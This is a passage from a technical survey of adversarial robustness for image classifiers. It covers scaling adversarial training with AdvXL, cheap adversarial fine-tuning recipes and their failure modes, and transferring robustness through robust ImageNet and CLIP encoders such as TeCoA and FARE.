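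Wang and colleagues say the full-size stage takes about 60% as much compute as the small-picture stage, but their settings imply 80%. The full-size stage uses a tenth as many pictures, each with four times the patches, and its attack doubles the compute. They also report that using the extra compute for a longer small-picture stage gave much worse results.

### Captions instead of labels

Photographs from the web have no ImageNet labels, so AdvXL trains the network to match each picture with its own caption, as CLIP does. A text encoder turns each caption into a list of numbers, or vector, and the network being trained does the same for each picture. For a batch of $n$ pairs, the loss is

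$$L=-\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\frac{e^{v_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{v_i\cdot t_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{v_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{v_j\cdot t_i/\tau}}\right]$$

where $v_i$ is the vector of picture $i$, $t_i$ is the vector of its caption, and both have length 1. Their product $v_i\cdot t_i$ measures how similar they are, and $\tau$ sets how much small differences in similarity matter. The first fraction is the probability of choosing the right caption for a picture, and the second is the probability of choosing the right picture for a caption. In effect, the other captions in the batch act as the wrong classes.

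Suppose a picture of a dog has similarities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10 to the captions "a dog on a beach", "a wolf in snow" and "a red car", and $\tau$ is 0.05. The probability of the right caption is then 72%. If an attack changes the pixels so that the first two similarities become 0.26 and 0.29, the probability drops to 35%. Training on the attacked picture with its original caption makes the network more resistant to such changes.

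Wang and colleagues take the text encoder from earlier, ordinary training and keep it frozen, so it adds little compute. The encoder's size hardly affects robust accuracy, which stayed between 62.2% and 62.3% across three sizes. After training on captions, the network goes through the full-size stage on ImageNet with ordinary labels.

### Network size, data and training length

Wang and colleagues then enlarged the network, the dataset and the training run. Their networks included ViT-L and ViT-H, which are larger vision transformers. Their datasets included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the usual ImageNet benchmark comes, and two sets of captioned pictures from the web, LAION-400M and DataComp-1B. The version of ImageNet-21K they used has about 13 million pictures, LAION-400M has about 400 million and DataComp-1B has about 1.3 billion.

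| Network | Data | Pictures processed in the first stage | Compute ($10^{19}$ operations) | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 256 million | 0.5 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 256 million | 1.7 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 256 million | 5.7 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 1.7 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 3.4 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
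| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 8.1 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 8.8 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 38.6 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

When training on ImageNet alone, enlarging the network soon brings little benefit. Going from ViT-B to ViT-L added 2.2 points of robust accuracy, but going from ViT-L to ViT-H added only 0.2 while more than tripling the compute.

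More varied data helped without extra compute. Training the ViT-L on ImageNet-21K for the same number of samples added 1.4 points, using each picture about 20 times instead of 200. Tripling the number of samples added another 2.2 points but doubled the total compute. On ImageNet alone, longer training gave diminishing gains in early trials.

With ImageNet-21K and the longer run, replacing the ViT-L with a ViT-H added 2.2 points instead of 0.2. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger networks need more data, which fits the CIFAR-10 scaling results. But the number of training samples also tripled between the two comparisons, so the larger dataset may not be the only reason for the bigger gain.

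The web collections brought the largest gains, but training on them also lasted longer. The ViT-H gained 7.7 points between ImageNet-21K and DataComp-1B, with 6.5 times as many samples and 4.8 times the compute. The table doesn't separate the effect of new images from that of longer training. The dataset's size probably matters for a run this long, since 5.12 billion samples are only about four passes through DataComp-1B but would be 4,000 passes through ImageNet.

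The best architecture also depends on scale. ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, was 1.7 points more robust than ViT-B/16 when both were trained with the same two stages on ImageNet alone. With LAION-400M, ViT-L/16 was 3.7 points more robust than ConvNeXt-L. Swin transformers need changes to suit small images, because their last stage would have a 3 by 3 grid of positions, smaller than their usual 7 by 7 window.

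### What each added point cost

Wang and colleagues trained their final networks for a short third stage on 6.4 million images that were 336 pixels wide. The largest, a ViT-g/14 with a billion parameters, reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Network | Compute ($10^{19}$ operations) | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Extra compute per added point ($10^{19}$ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
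| Swin-L | 5.3 | 78.9% | 59.6% | – |
| ViT-H/14 | 39.6 | 83.9% | 69.8% | 3.4 |
| ViT-g/14 | 63.4 | 83.9% | 71.0% | 20 |

The ViT-g is 11.4 points more robust than the Swin-L and took 12 times the compute. On average, each added point took about $5.1\times10^{19}$ operations, nearly as much as training the whole Swin-L. Going from ViT-H to ViT-g took about six times as much compute per point as going from Swin-L to ViT-H. Wang and colleagues estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout training would have taken about 20 times as much compute as their method.

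These totals are useful for comparing the networks with each other but not with the CIFAR-10 runs. They appear to count one forward pass for each attack step and one for the weight update, and to treat a multiplication and an addition as a single operation. The fuller count used for CIFAR-10 gives about $3\times10^{21}$ operations for the ViT-g, roughly twice the largest run by Bartoldson and colleagues, but barely changes the ratio of 12.

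Image size may explain a point or two of the gain, since the Swin-L trained only on images 224 pixels wide. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein's ConvNeXt-L gained 1.7 points when the test images were 320 pixels wide instead of 224.

The effect is much larger under the $\ell_2$ norm, where the same change in test size raised robust accuracy from 47.0% to 56.2%, probably because the attacker has to spread a fixed total change over more pixels. Although trained only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, AdvXL's ViT-g has 70.4% robust accuracy at the same $\ell_2$ radius, which is still a large improvement over a network tested at a similar size.

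Wang and colleagues have released the weights of both final networks, so a user with a limited budget doesn't need to repeat the training. The ViT-H is usually the better choice because it is only 1.2 points less robust than the other network and needs about 40% less computation per prediction. But at 336 pixels it still needs roughly 11 times as much computation as a Swin-L at 224.

### Whether the record still stands

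No published ImageNet classifier appears to have passed 71.0% at this radius by December 2026. RobustBench, the main leaderboard, is a poor guide here because it doesn't list AdvXL. In July 2026, Bunzel found that the leaderboard's highest ImageNet figure was 62.12%, for a Swin-L with MeanSparse added. The newest entries dated from 2024, and 29 of the 30 networks used no extra training data. The MeanSparse figure also needs caution, because attacks adapted to MeanSparse erased its apparent gains on CIFAR-10.

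Many of the leading entries are also closely related. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet networks as of February 2025. Seven were the ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L networks of Liu, Dong and colleagues, smaller versions of these, or networks built on their weights.

AdvXL's 71.0% therefore still rests on its developers' own AutoAttack run, though anyone can repeat that run with the released weights and test scripts. Other researchers have attacked the same networks in a different task. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) used them as the image encoder of LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, and scored its captions by their similarity to human-written ones.

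| Image encoder | Caption score, clean pictures | Caption score, attack at 4/255 | Caption score, attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 126.5 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| CLIP after two epochs of adversarial fine-tuning (FARE) | 117.3 | 35.1 | 18.0 |
| AdvXL, largest network | 110.4 | 76.6 | 47.1 |

The attack combined APGD attacks on the whole model. This is good evidence that AdvXL's robustness is real and extends beyond ImageNet labels, but it doesn't confirm the exact 71.0% figure. The comparison with FARE also favours AdvXL somewhat, because Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA's language part to work with the AdvXL encoder but inserted the FARE encoder into a finished model.

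In a follow-up, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested how well robust encoders keep their robustness when a linear map connects them to CLIP. AdvXL's encoders did much better than encoders trained adversarially on ImageNet alone. Malik and colleagues conclude that adversarial training on captioned images is the critical factor, and that scale alone is not enough. However, AdvXL's encoders were also larger and trained on far more images, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of captions from the effects of model and dataset size.

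The closest later result comes from AdvXL's first author. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained ΔCLIP, a version of CLIP, adversarially from the start. Like AdvXL, ΔCLIP was trained on DataComp-1B with progressively larger pictures and stronger attacks, but it had no final stage on ImageNet labels. It classifies a picture by comparing it with a short description of each class. ΔCLIP reached 74.8% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 60.0% robust accuracy at 4/255 under the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack.

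That roughly matches the Swin-L without any training on ImageNet labels, though with only 1,000 test images the margin of error is about 3 points. Training took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod. For ImageNet classification alone, AdvXL's ViT-H is more robust and, by the same rough count as in the tables above, needed about a third as much compute.

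## Adversarially fine-tuning an ordinary classifier

Few groups have the computing power to train the best ImageNet networks, but anyone can download an accurate ordinary classifier and try to make it robust with adversarial fine-tuning.

### The ten-epoch recipe

Jeddi and colleagues proposed a method with two steps:

1. Train a network on clean pictures in the usual way, or download one. For CIFAR-10 they trained a WRN-28-10 for 200 epochs.
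2. Fine-tune it on PGD examples for ten epochs, with a learning rate that starts low, rises over the first few epochs and then falls fast.

The learning rate starts low because networks tend to forget earlier training when the data changes, and large early updates could erase what the network learned from clean pictures. It then rises so that the network learns faster from the attacked pictures, and falls quickly so that the weights settle before robust overfitting begins.

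An experiment with a PreAct ResNet-18 supports lowering the learning rate quickly. Jeddi and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting network with six schedules, each of which halved the learning rate at regular intervals. Longer intervals raised robust accuracy on the training images but lowered both clean and robust accuracy on the test images.

| Dataset and radius | Method | Network | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy | Time |
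|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Fine-tuning | WRN-28-10 | 88.2% | 51.7% | 486 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD from scratch | WRN-32-10 | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 minutes |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Fine-tuning | WRN-28-10 | 68.2% | 23.3% | 486 minutes |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | PGD from scratch | WRN-28-10 | 62% | 20.5% | about 5,000 minutes |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | Fine-tuning | ResNet-50 | 69.5% | 43.0% | 32 hours |
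| ImageNet, 2/255 | PGD from scratch | ResNet-50 | 68.0% | 45.0% | about 280 hours |

A better starting network can help a lot. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 whose ordinary training had drawn on around a billion extra images reached 74.5% clean and 50.5% robust accuracy in the same 32 hours of fine-tuning.

The gain was much smaller on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training with Carmon and colleagues' 500,000 extra images, followed by the same fine-tuning, raised robust accuracy only from 51.7% to 52.8%. Carmon and colleagues used those images in adversarial training and reached 62.5% with the same architecture, under a somewhat different PGD attack. Extra data therefore seems to help far more in the adversarial phase than in the ordinary one.

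### How much computation it saves

Jeddi and colleagues report that adversarial fine-tuning is 8 to 10 times faster than PGD training. Their CIFAR-10 times differ by a factor of 11, but the 486 minutes for fine-tuning exclude the ordinary training that comes before it. They list 780 minutes for that training, on the slightly deeper network. Including it brings the total to 1,266 minutes and lowers the factor to about 4.3. On ImageNet, the factor is nearly 9 without ordinary training, and about 4 with it if ordinary training again takes about a seventh as long as PGD training. The larger factors apply only when an ordinary classifier has already been trained.

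The CIFAR-10 baseline is also weak. It is probably the seven-step run from the work on free adversarial training, so the hardware may have differed too. Jeddi and colleagues don't say whether that run stopped early. Their comparison also includes ATTA, which started from random weights and reached 51.0% in 134 minutes.

On ImageNet, single-step training from scratch was slightly more robust than fine-tuning (43.5%) and took 12 hours instead of 32. Fine-tuning's main advantage there was its clean accuracy, which was 8.5 points higher.

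### Whether a fully trained network is a good start

Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, argue that a fully converged ordinary network is a poor starting point for adversarial training. Their method, delayed adversarial training, begins with clean images and switches to PGD examples once the training loss flattens, but before the first cut in the learning rate. They count the loss as flat when it is within a set percentage of its average over the last few epochs.

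To test whether early adversarial examples are useful, they first attacked a fully trained robust network with examples made against its own earlier weights. The network classified examples from the early epochs almost as accurately as clean pictures. That doesn't prove that such examples taught the network nothing, but the switching experiments are more direct evidence. Switching from ordinary to adversarial training before the first cut in the learning rate gave better results than adversarial training throughout, while switching after it lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

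The table compares results for a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10. The fine-tuning time is an estimate that combines Jeddi and colleagues' epoch counts with the speeds Gupta and colleagues measured, and it assumes a ten-step attack.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy | Total time on two V100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD throughout, full run | 86.8% | 46.8% | 14.7 hours |
| PGD throughout, stopped early | 87.1% | 47.8% | 10.9 hours |
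| Delayed, stopped early | 87.9% | 51.9% | 4.1 hours |
| Full ordinary training, then ten-epoch fine-tuning | 88.2% | 51.7% | about 3.8 hours |

Delayed training and fine-tuning perform almost equally well here, so starting from a converged network did no harm. The learning rate could explain why the two groups disagree. When Gupta and colleagues switched to adversarial training late, the learning rate had already fallen to a tenth of its initial value or less, so the weights could change only slowly. Jeddi and colleagues raised it again, but neither group tried the other's schedule.

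Both methods cut total training by a factor of nearly 3 compared with a baseline that stops early. The evidence that they also improve robustness is weaker. On a ResNet-50, delayed training was 1.0 point less robust than the early-stopped baseline, and on a ResNet-18 it was 0.3 points more robust. Gupta and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0002. In tests by Pang and colleagues, raising it to 0.0005 added 4.5 points of robustness under PGD-10, so a better-tuned baseline might have matched both methods.

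### Results under AutoAttack

No one appears to have published AutoAttack results for the exact ten-epoch recipe. The closest tests used 40 epochs of fine-tuning on vision transformers, with a ten-step attack. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* reports 85.5% clean and 48.3% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ViT-B that started from ordinary ImageNet weights. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the same architecture in *FullLoRA* and reached 82.8% clean and 48.3% AutoAttack accuracy.

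Ordinary pretraining helps these transformers a lot. Starting from random weights lowered AutoAttack accuracy by about 16 points, because the network couldn't fit even its training images, reaching only about 30% robust accuracy on them. Neither pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21K nor doubling the fine-tuning to 80 epochs helped further.

However, 48.3% is unremarkable compared with the results of convolutional networks trained from scratch. Pang and colleagues reached 48.5% with a much smaller ResNet-18 and 52.2% with a 34-layer Wide ResNet.

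These results also give a rough estimate of the ten-epoch recipe's AutoAttack accuracy. AutoAttack accuracy was 1.8 points below PGD-20 accuracy for Mądry and colleagues' network and 4.6 points below for Yuan and colleagues' ViT-B. A similar drop would leave the recipe with 47% to 50%, above the 44.0% of Mądry and colleagues' network but below the best of the networks Pang and colleagues trained from scratch.

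Very short fine-tuning works less well when the network must also learn a new task. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pretrained networks on six small datasets, testing them on clean images, common corruptions and AutoAttack in three norms. The best combination of network and loss averaged 66% accuracy across these tests after 50 epochs of fine-tuning. The best average was 41% after five epochs, and 43% after 50 epochs of fine-tuning only the last layer.

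The three best networks in the five-epoch test had all already been adversarially trained, while the best such network in the 50-epoch test ranked ninth. Five epochs on a small dataset are also far fewer updates than ten epochs on CIFAR-10. Even shorter fine-tuning can be enough if the network is already robust. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models* (2021) reports that three epochs on CIFAR-10, or one on ImageNet, can extend a network's robustness from one norm to others.

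### Raising the radius gradually

An ordinary network may never learn a new task when the attack radius is fixed during fine-tuning. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six ordinary networks on five small datasets for 50 epochs. In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy rose from the first epoch. With attacks at 4/255, clean accuracy on held-out pictures passed 5% only around epoch 10 on Caltech256 (varied objects), around epoch 25 on Stanford Cars (car models) and after epoch 30 on FGVC-Aircraft (aircraft variants). Longer delays went with lower final accuracy, with a correlation above 90%.

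Their remedy, epsilon-scheduling, starts with no attack and then increases the radius. At epoch $t$ the radius is

$$\epsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1}\,\epsilon_g & T_1\le t<T_2\\[6pt] \epsilon_g & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

where $\epsilon_g$ is the final radius. With the default values of $T_1=12$ and $T_2=37$, the network first learns the task for 12 epochs, then faces a growing attack for 25 and the full one for 13. Skipping the attack in the first 12 epochs also saves about 20% of the computation, given the seven-step attack they used. The table shows results for a Swin-B, with robust accuracy under ten-step APGD.

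| Dataset and radius | Clean, fixed radius | Robust, fixed radius | Clean, gradual radius | Robust, gradual radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256, 4/255 | 80.0% | 57.2% | 85.4% | 56.4% |
| Stanford Cars, 4/255 | 60.2% | 29.7% | 84.7% | 43.2% |
| FGVC-Aircraft, 4/255 | 7.7% | 4.8% | 73.8% | 32.0% |
| Caltech256, 8/255 | 68.9% | 38.1% | 80.3% | 38.7% |
| Stanford Cars, 8/255 | 13.2% | 5.6% | 78.0% | 23.5% |
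| FGVC-Aircraft, 8/255 | 4.2% | 2.7% | 69.2% | 22.4% |

AutoAttack lowered the results for the gradual radius on cars and aircraft by only 0.6 to 1.2 points. The gradual radius gave higher clean accuracy than the fixed radius in all 30 pairs of network and dataset. It also gave higher robust accuracy in 28 pairs at 8/255, but at 4/255 the fixed radius did better in 9.

The attack radius has to increase slowly. When Ngnawé and colleagues trained the Swin-B on cars for 12 ordinary epochs and then jumped to 4/255, it ended with 1.9% clean accuracy. Jumping after five epochs gave 64.2%. This fits Gupta and colleagues' warning about switching late, but it also shows that a well-trained network can adapt if the attack grows gradually. The default timing isn't always the most robust. Raising the radius between epochs 5 and 25 gave 48.6% robust accuracy on cars at 4/255, 5.4 points above the default,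 but lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points.

Earlier work used the same idea when training from scratch. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), for example, raises the perturbation radius over the first ten epochs of training on ImageNet.

However, scheduling the radius doesn't make up for starting from an ordinary classifier. On aircraft at 4/255, a Swin-B already adversarially trained on ImageNet reached 56.5% robust accuracy when fine-tuned with a fixed radius, while an ordinary Swin-B fine-tuned with the schedule reached 32.0%. Their clean accuracies were almost equal.

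### Updating only some of the weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a layer's weight matrix $W$ unchanged and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices $B$ and $A$. In a ViT-B, a typical $W$ is 768 by 768, or about 590,000 weights. With a rank of 32, $B$ has 32 columns and $A$ has 32 rows, so together they have about 49,000 weights.

Yuan and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained transformers and found the largest differences in layer normalisation, which rescales the values entering each block. FullLoRA therefore adds a new normalisation, $\mathrm{LN}$, to the correction, so that a layer with input $x$ computes

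$$h = Wx + BA\,\mathrm{LN}(x)$$

It also applies such corrections to the first layer and the classification head, which LoRA usually leaves out. The table shows the results for a ViT-B on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, after 40 epochs on one RTX 3090.

| Weights updated | Trainable weights (millions) | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85.2 | 82.8% | 48.3% | 11.2 |
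| FullLoRA | 4.9 | 87.2% | 47.0% | 8.4 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 4.7 | 84.1% | 45.1% | 8.1 |
| Existing layer normalisation only | 0.04 | 35.6% | 21.0% | 7.8 |
| First layer only | 0.04 | 41.1% | 15.1% | 7.4 |

FullLoRA's robust accuracy is 1.3 points lower and its clean accuracy is 4.3 points higher, which is a good trade-off for many uses. Lowering the rank to 8 reduces the number of trainable weights to 1.3 million and gives 45.1% AutoAttack accuracy. With only 40,000 trainable weights, the network loses most of its clean accuracy and gains little robustness.

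Updating only 5% of the weights still takes 75% of the time of full fine-tuning, because every attack step runs through the whole network. In theory, freezing the other weights should save even less. A training step with a ten-step attack takes as much computation as 23 forward passes, and freezing removes at most one of those, or about 4%. The measured saving was 25%, probably because the code for full fine-tuning also computed unneeded weight gradients during the attack. If so, switching those off would save nearly as much time without freezing anything. The more dependable benefit is storage, since each new task adds 4.9 million weights instead of 85 million.

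### Loss of clean accuracy

Fine-tuning can remove much of the clean accuracy that made the starting network attractive. The ViT-B in the table fell from 98.7% to 82.8% after full fine-tuning, and Jeddi and colleagues' ResNet-50 fell from 76.0% to 69.5% on ImageNet. A common explanation, summarised in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026), is that some features help on clean pictures but are sensitive to small changes, much like the faint patterns described earlier.

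Much of the loss in accuracy can come early in fine-tuning. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) studies networks that find where a photograph was taken by matching it to pictures of known places. After three epochs of plain adversarial fine-tuning, the share of photographs with a correct first match had fallen by 9.5 points for one network and 6.9 for another. With the paper's method, ARAFT, the drops were 2.2 and 1.4 points.

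The better method depends on how much clean performance the user can give up. With the loss limited to 5 points, ARAFT reached 47.3% and 55.3% under attack, while plain fine-tuning produced no robust version. Without a limit, plain fine-tuning reached 56.1% and 58.3%, but it overtook ARAFT only after losing at least 13 points of clean performance. It makes sense to set a limit before training, save the weights after every epoch, and keep the most robust version within the limit.

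### How failures show

Transformers' gradients can also explode at the very beginning of adversarial training. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* reports that a ViT-B and a smaller transformer, DeiT-S, stayed at 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without gradient clipping, which in this case scaled down any gradient with a norm above 1. With clipping, they reached 48.3% and 47.3% under AutoAttack.

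| Failure | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Exploding gradients | Accuracy stays exactly at chance, and the gradient norm shoots up at the start | Clip the gradient |
| Delayed learning of a new task | Clean accuracy stays near chance for many epochs and then rises late or not at all | Start without an attack and raise the radius gradually |
| Sudden start of the attack | Clean accuracy is high at first, then drops to near chance and doesn't recover | Raise the radius over more epochs |
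| Learning rate too low | Clean and robust accuracy both end below those of a run that switched earlier | Raise the learning rate again, or switch before the first cut |
| Too few trainable weights | Clean accuracy falls far below that of full fine-tuning, with little robustness in return | Use a higher rank or adapt more layers |

Exploding gradients and delayed learning can both appear as flat accuracy, and recording the gradient norm helps distinguish them. Someone who plots only accuracy might wait dozens of epochs for a network that will never start learning.

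## Making one image encoder robust and reusing it

Adversarial fine-tuning makes a classifier robust only on its own task, so someone with ten tasks has to run the attack steps separately for each one. Robust pretraining avoids this by making one network robust on a large dataset. Each user then adapts that network with ordinary training or uses it unchanged. The shared part is usually an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. The amount of computation this saves depends on the number of tasks and on how much robustness remains after adaptation.

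### Robust ImageNet networks as a starting point

In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) compared four ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. One had ordinary training, and the other three had adversarial training with a 20-step attack, one each at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 4/255, an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 and an $\ell_2$ radius of 3. The researchers then adapted each network to six other datasets by retraining its last layers on varying numbers of clean images.

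The $\ell_2$ network had 57.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network, but it did better on the new tasks. The table gives clean accuracy after retraining three blocks of layers.

| New task | Training pictures | Ordinary ImageNet network | Robust ImageNet network | Random starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 100 | 23.5% | 37.9% | 19.1% |
| SVHN | 1,600 | 62.1% | 77.8% | 19.6% |
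| SVHN | 73,257 (all) | 95.3% | 96.0% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 48.5% | 51.9% | 12.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,600 | 79.7% | 83.8% | 31.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 (all) | 95.4% | 95.9% | 94.1% |

The largest gain, nearly 25 points, came on SVHN with 400 pictures. The robust network had almost no advantage with the full datasets. Utrera and colleagues think robust networks rely more on shapes and less on textures, and that shapes carry over better to new kinds of pictures.

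A network trained with a single attack step transferred almost as well as one trained with 20. By the formula used earlier, training with 20 steps takes about 14 times as much compute as ordinary training, and training with one step takes about 1.7 times as much. Most users don't need to do either, because they can download a robust ImageNet network and adapt it with the same amount of compute as an ordinary one.

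All these figures are clean accuracies. Utrera and colleagues didn't attack the adapted networks, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of them stayed robust.

### How much robustness transfers

In *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) took a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on ImageNet with perturbations of up to 5/255, froze everything except the last layer, and trained a new last layer on clean CIFAR-10 images. The resulting network had 88.3% accuracy on clean images and 22.7% under a PGD-20 attack. Starting from an ordinary ImageNet network gave 90.5% and 0.0%. Some robustness therefore transfers without adversarial training on the new task, but adversarially training the same architecture on CIFAR-10 gave 53.1% accuracy under attack.

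Here the robust network had lower clean accuracy than the ordinary one, whereas Utrera and colleagues found the opposite. They attribute the difference to their use of the $\ell_2$ norm. But their own $\ell_\infty$ network at 4/255 also slightly outperformed the ordinary one on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, so the number of retrained layers probably explains much of the difference.

Robustness transfers better between similar tasks. When Shafahi and colleagues trained a robust network on half of CIFAR-100's classes and gave it a new last layer, its robust accuracy was 25.2% on those classes and 15.9% on the other half.

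Which training method works better also depends on how much data the new task has. With very few pictures per class, training only the last layer on clean pictures gave higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarial fine-tuning. With more pictures, adversarial fine-tuning was more robust, though it took three times as long.

### When later fine-tuning removes the robustness

Retraining too many layers on clean pictures removes the robustness. Shafahi and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues into 17 blocks, reset the last few to random weights, and retrained those on clean pictures. Robust accuracy held steady when they retrained only the last blocks, but fell suddenly as they included more. Clean training does not penalize a network for losing robust features, and the network can often reduce its loss by using faint patterns instead.

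One way to preserve robustness is to penalise the network for changing its features:

$$\min_{w,\theta}\; L(w,\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\lVert z_\theta(x)-z_{\text{robust}}(x)\rVert_2$$

Here $w$ denotes the last layer's weights, $\theta$ all the other weights, $z_\theta(x)$ the features that feed the last layer, and $z_{\text{robust}}(x)$ the same features in the original robust network. The table shows the results of moving a robust CIFAR-100 network to CIFAR-10, with attacks at 8/255.

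| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.001 | 86.2% | 4.7% |
| 0.0025 | 81.9% | 15.4% |
| 0.005 | 79.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.1 | 73.4% | 18.6% |
| All layers frozen except the last | 72.1% | 17.7% |

With a penalty weight of 0.005, the network was as robust as the frozen one, and its clean accuracy was 7.3 points higher. The penalty needs no attack steps, and the robust features can be computed once and stored. Storing them rules out random cropping and flipping, because an altered image has different features.

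Tests of whether robustness survived should use more than one attack. When Shafahi and colleagues put five hidden layers on top of an ordinary ImageNet network, its CIFAR-100 accuracy under a PGD-20 attack rose to 6.6%. A 20-step attack with the CW loss reduced it to 0.0%, so the apparent robustness was gradient masking.

### Two ways to make CLIP robust

CLIP can classify pictures into categories it never trained on, without even a new last layer, by comparing a picture's embedding with those of short texts such as "a photo of a dog". This is called zero-shot classification. If the image encoder is robust, every task that uses it could become robust with no further training.

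Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced TeCoA, which fine-tunes the encoder on a labelled dataset. For a picture $x$ of class $y$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x'),\,t_y)}}{\sum_{k}e^{\cos(\phi(x'),\,t_k)}}$$

where $\phi$ is the image encoder, $x'$ is the attacked picture, and $t_k$ is the embedding of the text for class $k$. This is ordinary adversarial training with text embeddings in place of a last layer. Mao and colleagues report an average robustness gain of over 31 points across ImageNet and 15 datasets that the fine-tuning didn't use. The original version used a radius of only 1/255, a two-step attack and ten epochs.

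*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) points out two weaknesses of TeCoA. TeCoA uses only the texts for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so it can badly distort a picture's similarity to any other text. Its loss also uses cosine similarity, which depends only on an embedding's direction. Doubling an embedding's length doesn't affect the loss, but it can disrupt a larger system that uses the embedding as input.

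Their method, FARE, uses neither labels nor text. It keeps the embedding of the attacked picture close to the one that the original encoder $\phi_{\text{org}}$ gave the clean picture:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\lVert\phi(x')-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\rVert_2^2$$

The unaltered picture is one of the allowed choices of $x'$, so a low loss also means that clean pictures roughly keep their old embeddings. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that this roughly preserves their similarity to every text. For example, if an embedding of length 10 moves by 0.5, its cosine with any text embedding changes by at most $2\times0.5/10=0.1$.

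Schlarmann and colleagues trained both methods for two epochs on ImageNet with a ten-step attack. They estimate that this took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP originally, which ran for 32 epochs on 400 million pictures. The estimate is plausible, because two epochs of ImageNet involve 0.02% as many pictures and the attack multiplies the computation per picture by about eight or more.

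### Results on unseen tasks

The table gives results for a CLIP ViT-L/14 under the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack. The unseen tasks are 13 other datasets.

| Encoder and training radius | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Unseen tasks, clean | Unseen tasks, 2/255 | Unseen tasks, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
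| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

TeCoA is better on ImageNet, whose labels it trained on. On unseen tasks FARE keeps about 7 points more clean accuracy at either training radius, but it isn't clearly more robust.

FARE's half-point lead over TeCoA at 4/255 comes almost entirely from PCAM, a medical dataset with two classes. On PCAM, FARE has 50.0% accuracy on clean pictures and 50.2% under attack, which is what a network would get by always giving the same answer. Without PCAM, the averages are 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA.

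Robust accuracy also varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The FARE encoder trained and tested at a radius of 4/255 kept 74.4% accuracy on STL-10, a dataset of ten common objects and animals, but only 2.6% on aircraft variants. A robust encoder may therefore not be robust on a specialised task.

### Using the encoder inside a larger model

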